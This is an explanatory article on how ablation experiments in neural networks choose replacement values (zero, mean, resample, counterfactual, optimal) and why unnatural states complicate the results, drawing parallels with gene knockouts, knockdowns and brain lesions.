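# Ablation baselines in neural networks and the problem of unnatural states in knockout experiments

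## Removing a part to learn what it does

An ablation experiment on a neural network disables one component during a run, by overwriting its output, to see what depends on it. The value that replaces the output is called the baseline, or replacement value. It can be zero, the component's average output, its output on some other input, or a number the researcher has tuned. The choice matters because a network can react to an odd replacement value in ways that have little to do with the component's normal function. Biologists face a related problem when they delete a gene or destroy part of a brain. The resulting animal may be in a state that no healthy animal reaches, and some of its symptoms may come from that state and only indirectly from the missing part.

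All removal experiments rest on the inference that if a system loses an ability when a part is removed, the part contributed to that ability. Watching the intact system can't establish this, because a part can be active during a task without being needed for it. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, review a case from image classifiers, where some units respond mainly to one class of picture. When researchers silenced units and measured the drop in overall accuracy, they found little relationship between a unit's selectivity and its importance. Selectivity correlated weakly with the drop in accuracy on whichever class suffered most. Some selective units were critical for a single class, but many were unimportant.

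### Genes and brains

A knockout is a permanent change to an animal's DNA that abolishes a gene's function. According to UNSW Embryology's *Mouse Knockout*, geneticists do this by replacing the gene or disrupting it with an artificial piece of DNA. A version of a gene with no function left is called a null allele. Researchers raise mice without the gene, compare them with otherwise similar mice that have it, and infer the gene's normal role from the differences. NHGRI, the US National Human Genome Research Institute, dates the first knockout mice to 1989. A project to build a public collection of knockout mutations for each of the roughly 21,000 mouse genes began in 2006.

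The results of a gene knockout are often hard to interpret. According to NHGRI's fact sheet, about 15 percent of knockouts kill the mouse during development, and others produce no observable change. A dead embryo shows that development needed the gene, but says little about what the gene does. If the mouse is healthy, the gene may do nothing important, or other genes may have made up for its loss. A gene can also do different things in the embryo and the adult. Because a knockout mouse lacks the gene at every age, a symptom in the adult may come from a problem before birth.

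A knockdown is milder than a knockout. It temporarily or partially reduces the gene's product but leaves the gene intact. Researchers often do this by giving cells short pieces of RNA that cause them to destroy the gene's messenger RNA, the working copy from which they make protein. Some of the protein usually remains.

Neuroscience has two similar methods, lesions and temporary inactivation. A lesion destroys brain tissue, and if a behaviour is then impaired, researchers infer that the region is involved in producing it. Temporary inactivation silences the tissue for a while, so researchers can compare the same animal before, during and after. They can cool the tissue, inject a drug that suppresses firing, or use optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons sensitive to light so that a light source can control them. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) describes ablation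 as the counterpart of the lesion study in mechanistic interpretability, the effort to work out what algorithms a trained network runs.

Barrett and colleagues point out that silencing one chosen neuron in a living brain is technically difficult. In an artificial network, anyone with access to the weights can silence any unit and record how every other unit responds. But Geiger and colleagues observe that even a perfect ablation can show whether a model uses a concept, not how it does so.

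### What an ablation touches in a transformer

Most of the work on baselines concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each token it maintains a long list of numbers, the residual stream. Two kinds of component matter here. An attention head gathers information from other positions in the text, in a language model the current and earlier ones, and brings it to the position at hand. An MLP layer (a multilayer perceptron, a small network of simple nonlinear units) processes each position by itself. Both read from the residual stream, and both add their output to it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write the update at layer l as

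z_l = z_(l−1) + a_l + m_l

where z_l is the residual stream after the layer, a_l is the output of its attention heads and m_l the output of its MLP. After the last layer the model converts the sum into a prediction of the next token.

A component's activation is the set of numbers it outputs on a given input. Since the stream is a sum, it is easy to remove one head by replacing its output with zeros. This causes trouble because every later component then reads a sum with that output missing. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) notes that zeroing a component irrelevant to a task could push later components that do matter for the task off-distribution.

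An off-distribution state is one outside a system's natural range, the set of states the system reaches when nobody intervenes. For an animal, the natural range is called physiological conditions. The range depends on combinations of values as well as single values, because two activations that are each ordinary may never occur together.

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) removed attention heads one at a time by zeroing their contributions to the residual stream, and called the procedure "loosely similar" to a genetic knockout. They were studying induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it. If a surname has followed "Mrs" once, for example, an induction head makes that surname likelier after the next "Mrs". To gauge how well a model learns from what it has already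 read, they measured how much better it predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. The whole study included more than 50,000 ablations, and the results led them to attribute almost all of this gain to induction heads in small models built only from attention heads.

Even with the replacement value fixed at zero, the team had two ways to remove a head. In a full ablation, they replaced its output with zeros and let everything downstream recompute. In a pattern-preserving ablation, they first ran the intact model and saved its attention patterns, which record the positions each head attends to. They then ran the model again with the head zeroed and forced all heads to use the saved patterns. Later heads therefore attended to the same positions as before, and only the content they passed on could change. The main results use the pattern-preserving version.

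Ablation resembles a gene knockout only loosely. A knockout mouse grows up without the gene, whereas the network trains with the attention head in place and loses it for a single run. That timing is closer to the sudden inactivation of a brain region. Zero also means something different in the two cases. A cell without a protein contains zero molecules of it, which is a physical absence, while a zero activation is one of many values a component could output. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for the model.

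### The replacement values

A component has activation h(x) on input x. An ablation replaces h(x) with another value and lets the rest of the model run. Its effect is P(ablated model) − P(intact model), where P is a measure of performance such as average error. Several of the replacement values require a reference distribution D, the set of inputs from which the researcher takes normal activations.

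| Ablation | Value written in place of h(x) |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0 |
| Mean | E[h(x′)], the average over inputs x′ from D |
| Resample | h(x′), for an input x′ drawn at random from D |
| Noise | h(x + ε), where ε is random Gaussian noise |
| Counterfactual | h(π(x)), where π(x) is a matched version of x that lacks only the information under study |
| Optimal | a*, the constant that gives the ablated model the lowest average loss |

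*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that mean and resample ablation delete only what varies in a component's output across the reference distribution D, and preserve what is constant. The choice of D therefore determines what the ablation removes. If every text in D is English, the replacement still carries whatever the component writes for English text in general.

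Mean ablation averages the activations and runs the model once with that average, while resample ablation runs the model once with each borrowed activation and averages the effects. A single borrowed activation can give an unusual result, so McGrath and colleagues took replacements from 15 alternative prompts.

Noise ablation has two versions. The formula in the table follows McGrath and colleagues, who add noise to the input and record the component's output. In a language model, the noise is added to the numbers that encode the tokens. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) describes adding the noise directly to the component's value, which gives h(x) + ε.

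Counterfactual ablation needs a hand-made partner for each input. A standard example is the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the small language model GPT-2 completes with "John". Its partner is the same sentence with other names, drawn at random. A component that handles grammar should output much the same on both sentences, so replacing its activation with the one from the partner should change little. If the component instead tracks which name appeared twice, the replacement will carry information about the wrong names. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* calls this paired procedure "resample ablation", but Li and Janson reserve that term for an independent random draw.

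Li and Janson also distinguish total from partial ablation. An ablation is total if the replacement value is statistically independent of the input x, so the component transmits no information about x. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation are all total. Noise and counterfactual ablation are partial, because a noisy copy of h(x) still resembles h(x), and a matched sentence still shares most of its words with the original.

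### A worked example

A model small enough to check by hand shows what the baselines do. One component writes h = 100 + s, where s is +1 or −1 with equal chance, depending on the input. The model's task is to output s. A later unit, the reader, recovers it by computing

output = max(0, h − 99) − 1

When s = +1, h is 101 and the output is 2 − 1 = 1. When s = −1, h is 99 and the output is 0 − 1 = −1. The intact model makes no errors.

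The activation has a constant part, 100, and a part that carries information, s. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) divides the output of real attention heads in the same way, into a reference mean and a deviation from it. Zero ablation removes both, and mean ablation removes only the deviation.

Mean ablation sets h to 100 on every input, so the output is always max(0, 1) − 1 = 0. The true answer is +1 or −1, so the squared error is always 1. For a constant output c, the mean squared error is the average of (1 − c)² and (−1 − c)², or 1 + c², which is smallest at c = 0. The mean is therefore also the optimal baseline here, though it isn't always.

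Under zero ablation h is 0, so the reader computes max(0, −99) − 1 = −1 on every input. The model behaves as if s were always −1. Its squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, so the mean squared error is 2. By the formula 1 + c², half of that comes from not knowing s, and half comes from a false signal that the zero happens to produce. Li and Janson call the first kind of harm deletion and the second spoofing.

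Resampling also gives an average error of 2, but for a different reason. The borrowed h is 99 or 101 at random. Half the time it matches the true s and the error is 0, and half the time it gives the wrong sign and the error is 4. Over many draws the output averages 0, as it does under mean ablation, but the average error is twice as large.

For noise ablation the two versions are equivalent, because the component only adds 100 to its input. With noise of standard deviation 1, the mean squared error is about 0.73. That is lower than any total ablation can achieve, since the noisy value still contains a good deal of information about s. With a standard deviation of 10, the error is about 51. The method has no rule for how much noise counts as removal.

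In such a simple model, there are few ways to choose the partner input for counterfactual ablation, because the input contains only s. Redrawing s at random is the same as resampling the input. If the researcher instead always pairs an input with its opposite, the model outputs −s and the error is 4.

Neither zero nor the mean, h = 100, occurs naturally in this example, because the component outputs only 99 or 101. Mean ablation looks harmless here only because the downstream reader happens to respond linearly between those values. A unit that fired only when h was between 99.5 and 100.5 would never fire on natural inputs but would fire under mean ablation. Resampling keeps h at values that occur naturally, but it can create combinations of values that don't. If a second component also encoded s, the model would often receive +1 from one component and −1 from the other on the same input.

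Suppose we add one more unit, max(0, 50 − h), to the output. On natural inputs h is 99 or 101, so the unit contributes 0. The model gives the same answers as before, and no test of its ordinary behaviour could reveal the change. Mean and resample ablation also give the same errors as before. But zeroing the component activates the new unit, which contributes 50, so the output jumps from −1 to 49 and the mean squared error rises from 2 to 1 + 49² = 2402. The component plays the same role in both models, and ablating it removes the same amount of information, yet the zero-ablation score makes it look about 1,200 times as important in the second. The new unit is a hidden pathway, a computation that natural inputs never activate but an intervention can.

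Real networks may contain milder versions of this. Olsson and colleagues raise the possibility that zeroing a head shifts the input to an MLP layer enough to "break" its neurons, even if the head had no meaningful role. Partly for this reason, they treat their ablations as only suggestive evidence that induction heads are the main mechanism in models with MLP layers. In the toy model, the equations show where the 2402 comes from. A researcher studying a large network or a knockout mouse has only the results before and after the removal. The measured effect combines the loss of function with the effects of an unnatural state, and the experiment alone does not separate them.

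## The case for complete removal

Researchers who zero a component or delete a gene usually want to know whether the system can do without it. They are asking about absence, so they see little sense in replacing the part with something ordinary. If a network still does its task with a component's output at zero, or a fly without a certain gene develops and breeds normally, the system didn't need the part, however strange a state the removal caused. The part may still have been doing work that other parts took over once it was gone. But a milder intervention can't show even that the system didn't need the part, because whatever it left behind might have been enough.

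### What a mean leaves in place

Because the residual stream is a sum, zeroing a component is the same as deleting it. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* explains that an engineer can cut out a zeroed head and leave the rest of the model unchanged. A mean-ablated head can also be cut out, but the model must then add the head's average output, a fixed list of numbers, to the stream on every input. In GPT-2 Small, 768 fixed numbers would replace a head with about 197,000 parameters.

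The model may depend on those fixed numbers. Suppose a head writes the same vector c on every input in the reference distribution. Mean and resample ablation both replace c with itself, so the head's measured importance is zero whatever effect c has downstream. Testing whether the model needs c requires replacing it with a different value. Real heads' outputs vary from input to input, but the same reasoning applies to the constant part of those outputs.

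The narrower the reference distribution, the more of a head's output is constant across it. If the distribution contains only maths problems, mean ablation is suited to studying how the model distinguishes between problems, but not what it needs in order to do maths at all.

Zeroing also suits the question of how to build a behaviour from scratch. An empty network has no other components to supply average activations, so the list of parts must include everything the behaviour relies on, even constants. Zero also requires no reference distribution, so two laboratories with different prompts will use the same replacement value.

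### Zeroing heads in reasoning models

The lack of a good reference distribution was a practical problem for *Thinking Sparks!*, which studies how training language models to reason step by step changes them. For each model, the team traced a circuit, the subset of components that seems to produce a behaviour. They then looked for attention heads that appeared in the circuit only after the training, and called these reasoning heads. To test them, they zeroed groups of roughly 5 to 10 heads and ran the model on maths and science questions.

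A mean is easy to interpret when all the prompts follow one template, because the tenth word then plays the same role in every sentence. Worked solutions to maths problems vary in length and content, so at a given position one may contain algebra while another contains a check of the answer. In a pilot on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the team tried mean ablation with a separate average for each position, comparing five reasoning heads with five heads from the original model's circuit. Ablating either group lowered the score on problems from the AMC, an American school maths competition, from about 60 to about 50.

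The team took this as a sign that mean ablation distinguished poorly between the two groups, so they chose zero ablation. That is a weak reason by itself, because the two groups may really have mattered equally. A better reason is the difficulty of finding a suitable reference distribution. The scores below are the percentages of problems solved under zero ablation. AIME is a harder maths competition, GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions, and the "general-knowledge heads" come from a circuit for trivia questions.

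| Model | Heads set to zero | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | None | 30.0 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 66.2 |
| | Reasoning heads | 26.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 |
| | Original model's heads | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 53.0 |
| | General-knowledge heads | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 billion parameters | None | 40.0 | 43.3 | 35.3 | 81.9 |
| | Reasoning heads | 53.3 | 46.6 | 35.8 | 78.3 |
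| | Original model's heads | 53.3 | 43.3 | 37.3 | 83.1 |
| | General-knowledge heads | 50.0 | 50.0 | 34.3 | 79.5 |

Zeroing does separate the groups in the smaller model, though not always in the expected direction. Zeroing the reasoning heads lowers the score more on AIME, but zeroing the original model's heads lowers it more on GPQA and AMC. Some of the differences are small. A year's AIME has 30 problems, so the drop from 30.0 to 26.6 is one problem.

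The general-knowledge heads are harder to interpret. Without them, the smaller model scores zero on every test. This may be because the heads do something every task requires, or because removing them pushes later components so far off-distribution that the model can no longer write a usable answer.

The results for the larger model are easier to interpret. Zeroing any of the three groups of heads raised its 2024 AIME score by at least ten points. Whatever caused the rise, the model didn't need those heads for that test, even if zeroing them put it in an unnatural state.

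In the main text, the team treats a drop in performance as strong causal evidence that the heads form a critical part of the reasoning circuit. The data can support only the narrower claim in the appendix, that a large drop is evidence of necessity under complete removal. The team describes zeroing there as a deliberately aggressive test of what happens when a group of heads is switched off completely. They don't present zero as the uniquely correct replacement value, and they leave counterfactual, resample and optimal ablation to future work.

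### Why geneticists trust null alleles

Geneticists like null alleles for a similar reason. A knockdown usually leaves some protein, so if the animal looks normal, the remaining protein may have been enough. A deletion that destroys the essential part of the gene leaves no such remainder, and researchers can confirm the deletion by sequencing the DNA.

Knockdowns also have off-target effects, meaning that the molecule used to suppress one gene disturbs something else in the cell. Much of the evidence comes from zebrafish, whose genes researchers studied for nearly two decades with morpholinos. These short synthetic molecules bind to a gene's messenger RNA and stop the cell from processing it or making protein from it. Researchers injected them into embryos of two to four cells and looked for defects as the fish developed. Once gene editing became practical, they could compare these fish with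 true mutants.

Kok, Shin and colleagues (2015), in *Reverse genetic screening reveals poor correlation between morpholino-induced and mutant phenotypes*, bred zebrafish with mutations in more than 20 genes. Only a small proportion of the genes mattered for the embryo's development. For ten genes, the mutants lacked the defects that earlier morpholino studies had reported. According to a later zebrafish study, *Acute multi-sgRNA knockdown of KEOPS complex genes reproduces the microcephaly phenotype*, this work found that approximately 80 percent of morpholino defects were absent in mutants. Kok and colleagues thought their results were unlikely to be due to working RNA that the mother supplies to the egg, which can make a mutant embryo look normal.

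The usual controls don't always catch the problem. In a rescue experiment, researchers knock down a gene and then supply RNA from which the cell can make the missing protein. If the defect disappears, they conclude that the loss of the protein caused it. Law and Sargent (2014), in *The Serine-Threonine Protein Kinase PAK4 Is Dispensable in Zebrafish*, report a case where this inference failed. They had earlier reported defects after knocking down the gene pak4 with a morpholino, but when they disabled the gene itself, the fish were normal and fertile. They ruled out ways the mutants might still have had a working gene, such as a duplicate copy or an alternative form of the protein. They concluded that a morpholino can produce a misleading defect even when a rescue experiment supports it.

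Another common control uses a similar molecule that matches no gene. *The neuronal migration hypothesis of dyslexia* (Guidi, Velayos‐Baeza and colleagues, 2018) describes its use in rat embryos. One group received RNA against DCDC2, a gene linked to dyslexia, and another received RNA with no predicted target. Comparing the groups separates the effect of the RNA against DCDC2 from any harm done by the procedure. But that RNA also has accidental matches elsewhere, and a control with a different sequence can't reveal their effects. Knockdowns of this kind helped establish the idea that dyslexia arises when young neurons fail to reach their proper place, which Guidi and colleagues think the field should reconsider.

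*Consensus guidelines for the use and interpretation of angiogenesis assays* states that researchers can show that a morpholino blocks its target but can never rule out that it has other effects. *Reverse Genetics in Zebrafish* (2016) therefore argues that morpholinos shouldn't be used alone and that guidelines should require defined mutants.

### Knocking down a gene that isn't there

When a knockdown causes a defect and a null allele doesn't, the null result may still be the misleading one, because the mutant may have adapted to the loss of the gene by increasing the activity of others. *Genetic compensation induced by deleterious mutations but not gene knockdowns* (Rossi, Kontarakis and colleagues, 2015) proposed this explanation for the zebrafish gene egfl7. Researchers can distinguish compensation from an off-target effect by performing the knockdown in an animal that already lacks the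 gene. If the knockdown still causes the defect, it must be acting on something other than its target. If it causes no defect, it was probably working through its target in the original experiment, and the healthy mutant needs another explanation, such as compensation.

Scanlan and Robin (2024), in *Genetic characterization of candidate ecdysteroid kinases in Drosophila melanogaster*, carried out this experiment in fruit flies. Ecdysteroid kinases are enzymes that attach a phosphate group to ecdysteroids, the hormones that control moulting and growth in insects. Scanlan and Robin suspected that two genes, pkm and Wall, encoded such enzymes. They made null alleles of both by deleting large parts of each gene, including a section the enzyme needs to bind ATP, which supplies the phosphate. Flies missing pkm, Wall or both developed normally, and the mutant stocks bred for several generations.

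Knockdowns gave very different results. Scanlan and Robin used three RNA constructs that between them targeted different parts of pkm's messenger RNA. None stopped development at 25°C, but at 29°C, with an extra gene to make the knockdown more efficient, all three reduced survival. Some flies died before emerging as adults. Others emerged, fell into the soft food and couldn't get out. One of the constructs against Wall also made flies drown in their food, which suggests a common artefact, even though researchers often take agreement between several constructs as a sign that an effect is genuine.

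They then used one of the pkm constructs in flies with the null allele. If compensation protected the mutants, the knockdown should not have harmed them, but it killed about as many as before. In two independently bred mutant lines, the odds ratios for survival compared with flies that had a normal copy of pkm were 1.67 and 1.02, where 1 means no difference, and neither differed significantly from 1. Scanlan and Robin concluded that the deaths came from off-target effects. The evidence is strong but not conclusive. The confidence interval for the first line runs from 0.94 to 3.0, which does not rule out a partial protective effect. Also, pkm is on the X chromosome, and the daughters in these crosses inherited a working copy from their fathers, so only the sons lacked it entirely.

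An earlier study used the same RNA constructs to argue that pkm helps regulate how neurons form connections. Scanlan and Robin suggest that off-target effects may explain those findings too, and they recommend repeating the work with null alleles, which they call the gold standard for studying gene function.

Deleting a gene doesn't guarantee a clean result either. When Scanlan and Robin used gene editing to disrupt pkm in the body tissues of developing flies, the adults had uncoordinated limbs and could barely move. Flies that inherited a pkm deletion had no such defect. The editing may have cut DNA elsewhere or disturbed nod, the gene that contains pkm. An apparent null may also be incomplete. Cunningham, Bellipanni and colleagues (2020), in *Deletion of morpholino binding sites (DeMOBS) to assess specificity of morphant phenotypes*, note that a cell can sometimes splice around a mutation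 or start making the protein from a later point in the RNA. In their own method, they alter the site where a morpholino binds in fish but try to leave the gene working. If the morpholino still causes a defect in these fish, the defect is off-target.

### Is zero the same as absence?

Only part of the geneticists' argument applies to networks. Their main complaint about knockdowns is that the molecule used to suppress a gene also acts on the wrong genes. Overwriting a single attention head with zero or a mean doesn't have this problem. The concern that does carry over is that some of the part's function may remain, but the analogy has a weakness here because zero is an arbitrary value for most components.

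In the toy model, the component writes h = 100 + s and the reader computes max(0, h − 99) − 1. If we move the 100 into the reader, the component writes h = s and the reader computes max(0, h + 1) − 1. Every input still gives the same output, but zeroing the component now makes the output 0 and the mean squared error 1, whereas the error was 2 in the first version. Mean ablation gives an error of 1 in both versions. The zero-ablation score therefore depends partly on how the network divides a constant between two components, which doesn't affect its behaviour.

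A defender of zeroing can answer that it tests exactly what differs between the two versions, since in the first the reader depends on a constant that the component supplies. This is true, but the reader depends on the 100 only because it subtracts 99. The component is needed to offset that subtraction, so a researcher who wants to know where the network computes s will learn little from zeroing it.

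The same ambiguity appears in a search for circuits in GPT-2 Small. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits* describes a procedure that starts at the last layer and ablates one component at a time. If the model's predictions change by less than a chosen threshold, the procedure permanently removes the component, or replaces it with its average output if the search uses mean ablation. In one task, the model had to supply the last letter of an acronym, such as the O in CEO after "The Chief Executive Officer". At the same threshold, the search generally kept more components under zero ablation than under mean ablation. Zero ablation could shrink the model by at most about 20 percent before accuracy collapsed, and repeated runs gave inconsistent results. Mean ablation shrank it by 33 percent, leaving only two attention heads and all the MLP layers, and the smaller model still got every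 test example right.

*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* attributes the difference to off-distribution effects and suggests that zeroing is too aggressive. Yet GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, so the successful two-head model still contains the average outputs of the other 142. The result shows that two heads are enough if those constants stay, but leaves open whether they would be enough without them. Some of the constants may help to produce the right letter, and others may only keep later components in their usual range, but the search under zero ablation counts both kinds as necessary.

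Zero is a less arbitrary baseline for some networks. Stochastic depth, for example, switches off whole layers at random during training. A layer that is off adds nothing to the residual stream, so later layers learn to work without it. Zeroing that layer after training therefore puts the network in a state that occurred often during training. This defence covers only the kinds of removal used in training, and a network trained with whole layers missing may still behave abnormally when a researcher zeroes a single head. Stochastic depth also keeps the network from depending heavily on any one layer, so removing a layer may have little effect even if it contributes a lot when present.

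## Replacing a component with an ordinary or neutral value

Zeroing tests whether a model can do without a component altogether. Many researchers want to know only whether the component supplies information about the current input that the model uses for the task. Later components may also rely on its usual output level, and these researchers would rather not disrupt that reliance. For them, a good replacement value carries no information about the input and otherwise disturbs the run as little as possible.

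*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), which describes a method for testing explanations of how a network works, argues for a narrow reading of "this component doesn't matter." The method comes from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. If the claim meant that the rest of the model never uses the component's output, a researcher could test it by replacing the output with enormous numbers. That would wreck the model's behaviour even when the component had nothing to do with the task, so researchers must mean something else. Redwood Research thinks they usually mean that the model may depend on the general distribution of the component's outputs, but not on which output goes with which input. Zeroing a component tests a different claim because it also removes that distribution.

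### Averaging the output

Mean ablation removes what varies over the reference distribution but keeps what is constant, so it can miss a model's reliance on constant information. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* illustrates this with a tiny transformer whose weights come from a written program, so its algorithm is known exactly. At each place in a string, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its attention heads receives the raw input, but the model uses only the position of each character from that connection. The third character is third in every string, so replacing the connection's value with one from another string changes nothing, and neither would averaging over strings. Both methods would therefore make the connection look unnecessary. Zeroing the value erases the positions, so the connection appears essential. The correct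 result depends on whether the researcher counts keeping track of position as part of the task.

An average can also be a value that the component never outputs. Suppose a component represented the days of the week as seven points on a circle. The mean would be the centre of the circle, which doesn't correspond to any day. Later components might treat the centre as "no information", or they might respond arbitrarily, because they never received it during training.

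A model's arbitrary response to an ablation can make performance better as well as worse. For example, a model that estimates house prices may have a component that contributes nothing to its estimates for some houses. If replacing the component's output with its mean happens to push those estimates up, the ablation will seem to help when they were too low and to do harm when they were too high.

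The mean is easiest to defend when the rest of the model responds roughly linearly to the component. Li and Janson point out that if the output is a linear function of the activation, and the researcher measures squared error, then no constant does better than the mean (provided the strength of the response doesn't depend on the activation). But they add that most models are highly nonlinear, and for those the mean may be an arbitrarily poor choice.

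Researchers also have to make sure that the average is uninformative. They normally compute a separate average for each position in the prompt. If the prompts differ in length, only the longest one has a token at the last position, and the "average" there is that prompt's own activation. Li and Janson avoided this by pooling all positions from the end of the shortest prompt onwards.

### Borrowing an output from another input

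Resample ablation replaces a component's output with one the component produced on another input, which avoids the impossible values that averaging can create. An attention head in GPT-2 Small outputs many numbers at once, and a borrowed output keeps the relationships among them. Over many draws, borrowed outputs also keep the numbers' usual spread. The replacement removes the connection between the output and the current input, but it adds specific information about the wrong input, which may contradict everything else in the run.

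Averaging activations and averaging effects give different results even in a simple linear case. Suppose a component outputs a number h with variance V, and the rest of the model multiplies it by k. Mean ablation replaces h with its average, so the mean squared change in the output is k²V. Resampling replaces h with an independent draw h′, and the mean squared change is

k² E[(h′ − h)²] = 2k²V

Resampling therefore doubles the damage measured under mean ablation, although both methods remove all information about the input. This is why the component that wrote 100 + s gave an error of 1 under mean ablation and 2 under resampling. In general, the average squared error after resampling is the squared error of the average output plus the variance of the outputs around that average, and this variance comes from the borrowed values.

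In a nonlinear model, mean ablation can be more misleading than resampling. If a component outputs +1 and −1 equally often, and the next unit uses only the absolute value, |h|, then the sign has no effect on the model. Resampling keeps |h| at 1, so it correctly shows no damage. Mean ablation sets h to its mean of 0, which changes |h| from 1 to 0 and makes the sign look important.

The practical drawback of resampling is noise. When McGrath and colleagues averaged over their 15 replacement prompts, the ablated layer's direct contribution to the predicted word fell to about zero, as it should if the ablation works. But the contribution under individual replacements varied substantially around that average.

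### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research used resampling to test whole explanations of a network as well as single components. Such an explanation specifies which components matter and what each one computes. It also implies which replacements for each component should make no difference.

Suppose a small network receives three numbers. According to a proposed explanation, component A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, component B does the same for the second number, component D checks whether either test succeeded, and component C is irrelevant. If the input is (5, 6, 7), a researcher can replace A's output with its output on (8, 0, 4), because the first number is greater than 3 in both inputs. The researcher can do the same for D, because at least one test succeeds on each input. C's output can come from any input.

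Causal scrubbing makes all the permitted replacements in the same run. It starts at the model's output and works backwards. For each component that matters, it picks a random input that agrees with the original on whatever the component is supposed to compute, then repeats the process for the components that feed into that one. The irrelevant components that feed into a given component all take their values from one random input, which keeps them consistent with one another. If the explanation is correct, the model should perform about as well as before.

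Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. They scored each explanation on a scale where 100 percent is the model's normal loss and 0 percent is the loss after randomly shuffling the correct answers. All the explanations included a claim about which three heads pass the important checks to the output. Adding an account of how two of these heads count parentheses gave a score of 88 percent, and adding instead an account of how the third head tracks nesting gave 84 percent. With both accounts, the score was 72 percent, and a single run could combine activations from up to 51 different inputs.

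They also tested explanations of induction heads in a two-layer model. The standard account, in which the head matches a single earlier token, recovered only 35 percent of performance. When they allowed information to flow through several more pathways, for example by letting the head match three consecutive tokens instead of one, the score rose to 86 percent. Zeroing induction heads had already shown that they matter to small models, and scrubbing showed that the standard account of how they work was incomplete.

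A high score doesn't prove an explanation correct. If two features always occur together in the dataset, the test can't distinguish a detector of one from a detector of the other. Replacing activations independently can also improve the model's performance by accident. When the outputs of two components tend to rise and fall together, drawing them from separate inputs makes their sum less variable. If that variation was harming performance, an explanation that omits the correlation will score too high.

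Intermediate scores are also hard to interpret. In a comment posted some months later, one co-author admitted to being confused about whether a score of 20 or 50 percent meant that an explanation was basically wrong, or mostly right with some minor factors missing. In another comment, co-author Buck Shlegeris still calls the metric the most reasonable one available by a large margin, but he says the project mainly produced negative results about interpretability, which helped persuade the group to leave the field. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, the full procedure is also often impractical, because the number of paths to be treated separately grows exponentially with the number of layers.

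### Matching the prompts

Borrowed activations can cause trouble by contradicting the rest of the run. Counterfactual ablation tries to avoid this by borrowing them from a nearly identical input. Researchers have studied it most on indirect object identification, the task in the example about Mary, John and the apple, where the model has to supply the name that appears only once.

Resampling works badly here because the standard dataset has 15 sentence templates, so the position that holds "Mary" in one prompt may hold a verb or a comma in another. The resampled activation then carries information about the wrong grammar as well as the wrong name. A matched prompt avoids this by changing only the names.

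The choice of partner prompt determines what the ablation removes. In an example from Li and Janson, Charlie replaces Alice both times she appears, and David replaces Bob. The repeated name changes, but it is still the first name in the sentence. A component that records only the pattern that the first name is repeated would have much the same output on both prompts and could look unimportant. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* describes another kind of partner, with three different names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". No name is repeated, so the ablation also removes the pattern.

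Another common task uses sentences such as "The conflict began in 1889 and ended in 18", which the model should complete with a number above 89. The partner prompt changes the first year to 1801, so it no longer favours late years over early ones. All the prompts follow one template. Li and Janson found that even ordinary resampling did relatively little damage on this task, but a relatively large amount on the indirect-object task. They attribute the difference to how well the words line up between prompts.

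This need for alignment makes matched prompts hard to build for most of what language models do. For example, Li and Janson consider studying negation by pairing "Paris is a city in the country of" with "Paris is not a city in the country of". The extra word shifts everything after it by one position, so a component processing "city" in the first prompt receives the activation for "a" from the second. Reversing the order of two directions, or misspelling a word so that it breaks into more tokens, causes the same problem. The right partner is even less clear when the behaviour is broad, such as doing arithmetic or writing grammatically, and the text comes from the model's ordinary training data.

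Researchers also have to decide, for each new task, which information the partner should lack. Because the ablation is only partial, the partner may still supply information that helps the model, so the ablation may understate the component's importance. Any contradiction that remains will tend to make the ablation overstate it.

### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson ask for the best performance the model could have achieved on the task without a given component. They hold everything else in the model fixed and require a total ablation.

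Even with an ordinary or neutral replacement value, an ablation can harm the model by inserting false information (spoofing) as well as by removing true information (deletion). A spoofed model may treat the input as if it were a different one, or it may receive contradictory signals and enter a state that never arose in training. All total ablations cause the same deletion because they leave no information about the input in the component, so Li and Janson attribute differences in their effects to spoofing.

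Li and Janson illustrate the distinction with a classifier that has only two possible inputs and relies entirely on one component to tell them apart. Normally it assigns probability 1 to the correct label. If it lost the component's information and responded sensibly, it would give each label a probability of one half. They measure damage by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. For the sensible response, the divergence from the normal output would be log 2, or about 0.69. If the researcher instead inserts the component's activation from the other input, the model gives the correct label a probability of 0, and the divergence is infinite. Resampling would do this half the time, so its average damage would be infinite too.

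The example also shows that a natural activation can still spoof the model. An unnatural value does not spoof it if later components respond just as they would to the original.

### Finding the best constant

Optimal ablation replaces the component's activation with the constant that does the least damage. Write M(x) for the intact model's prediction on input x, and M(x, a) for its prediction when the component's activation is fixed at a. The average loss with that constant is

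g(a) = E[L(M(X, a), M(X))]

where L is the divergence between the two predictions and X is drawn from the reference distribution. The optimal constant a* is the value of a that makes g(a) smallest.

The loss compares the ablated model's predictions with the intact model's, not with the correct answers. The intact model therefore has a loss of zero, and the loss gap caused by an ablation is the ablated model's loss. Li and Janson prefer this comparison partly because some components may lower performance on the task under study while helping with others. Removing such a component could raise the model's accuracy on that task but would still change what the model does.

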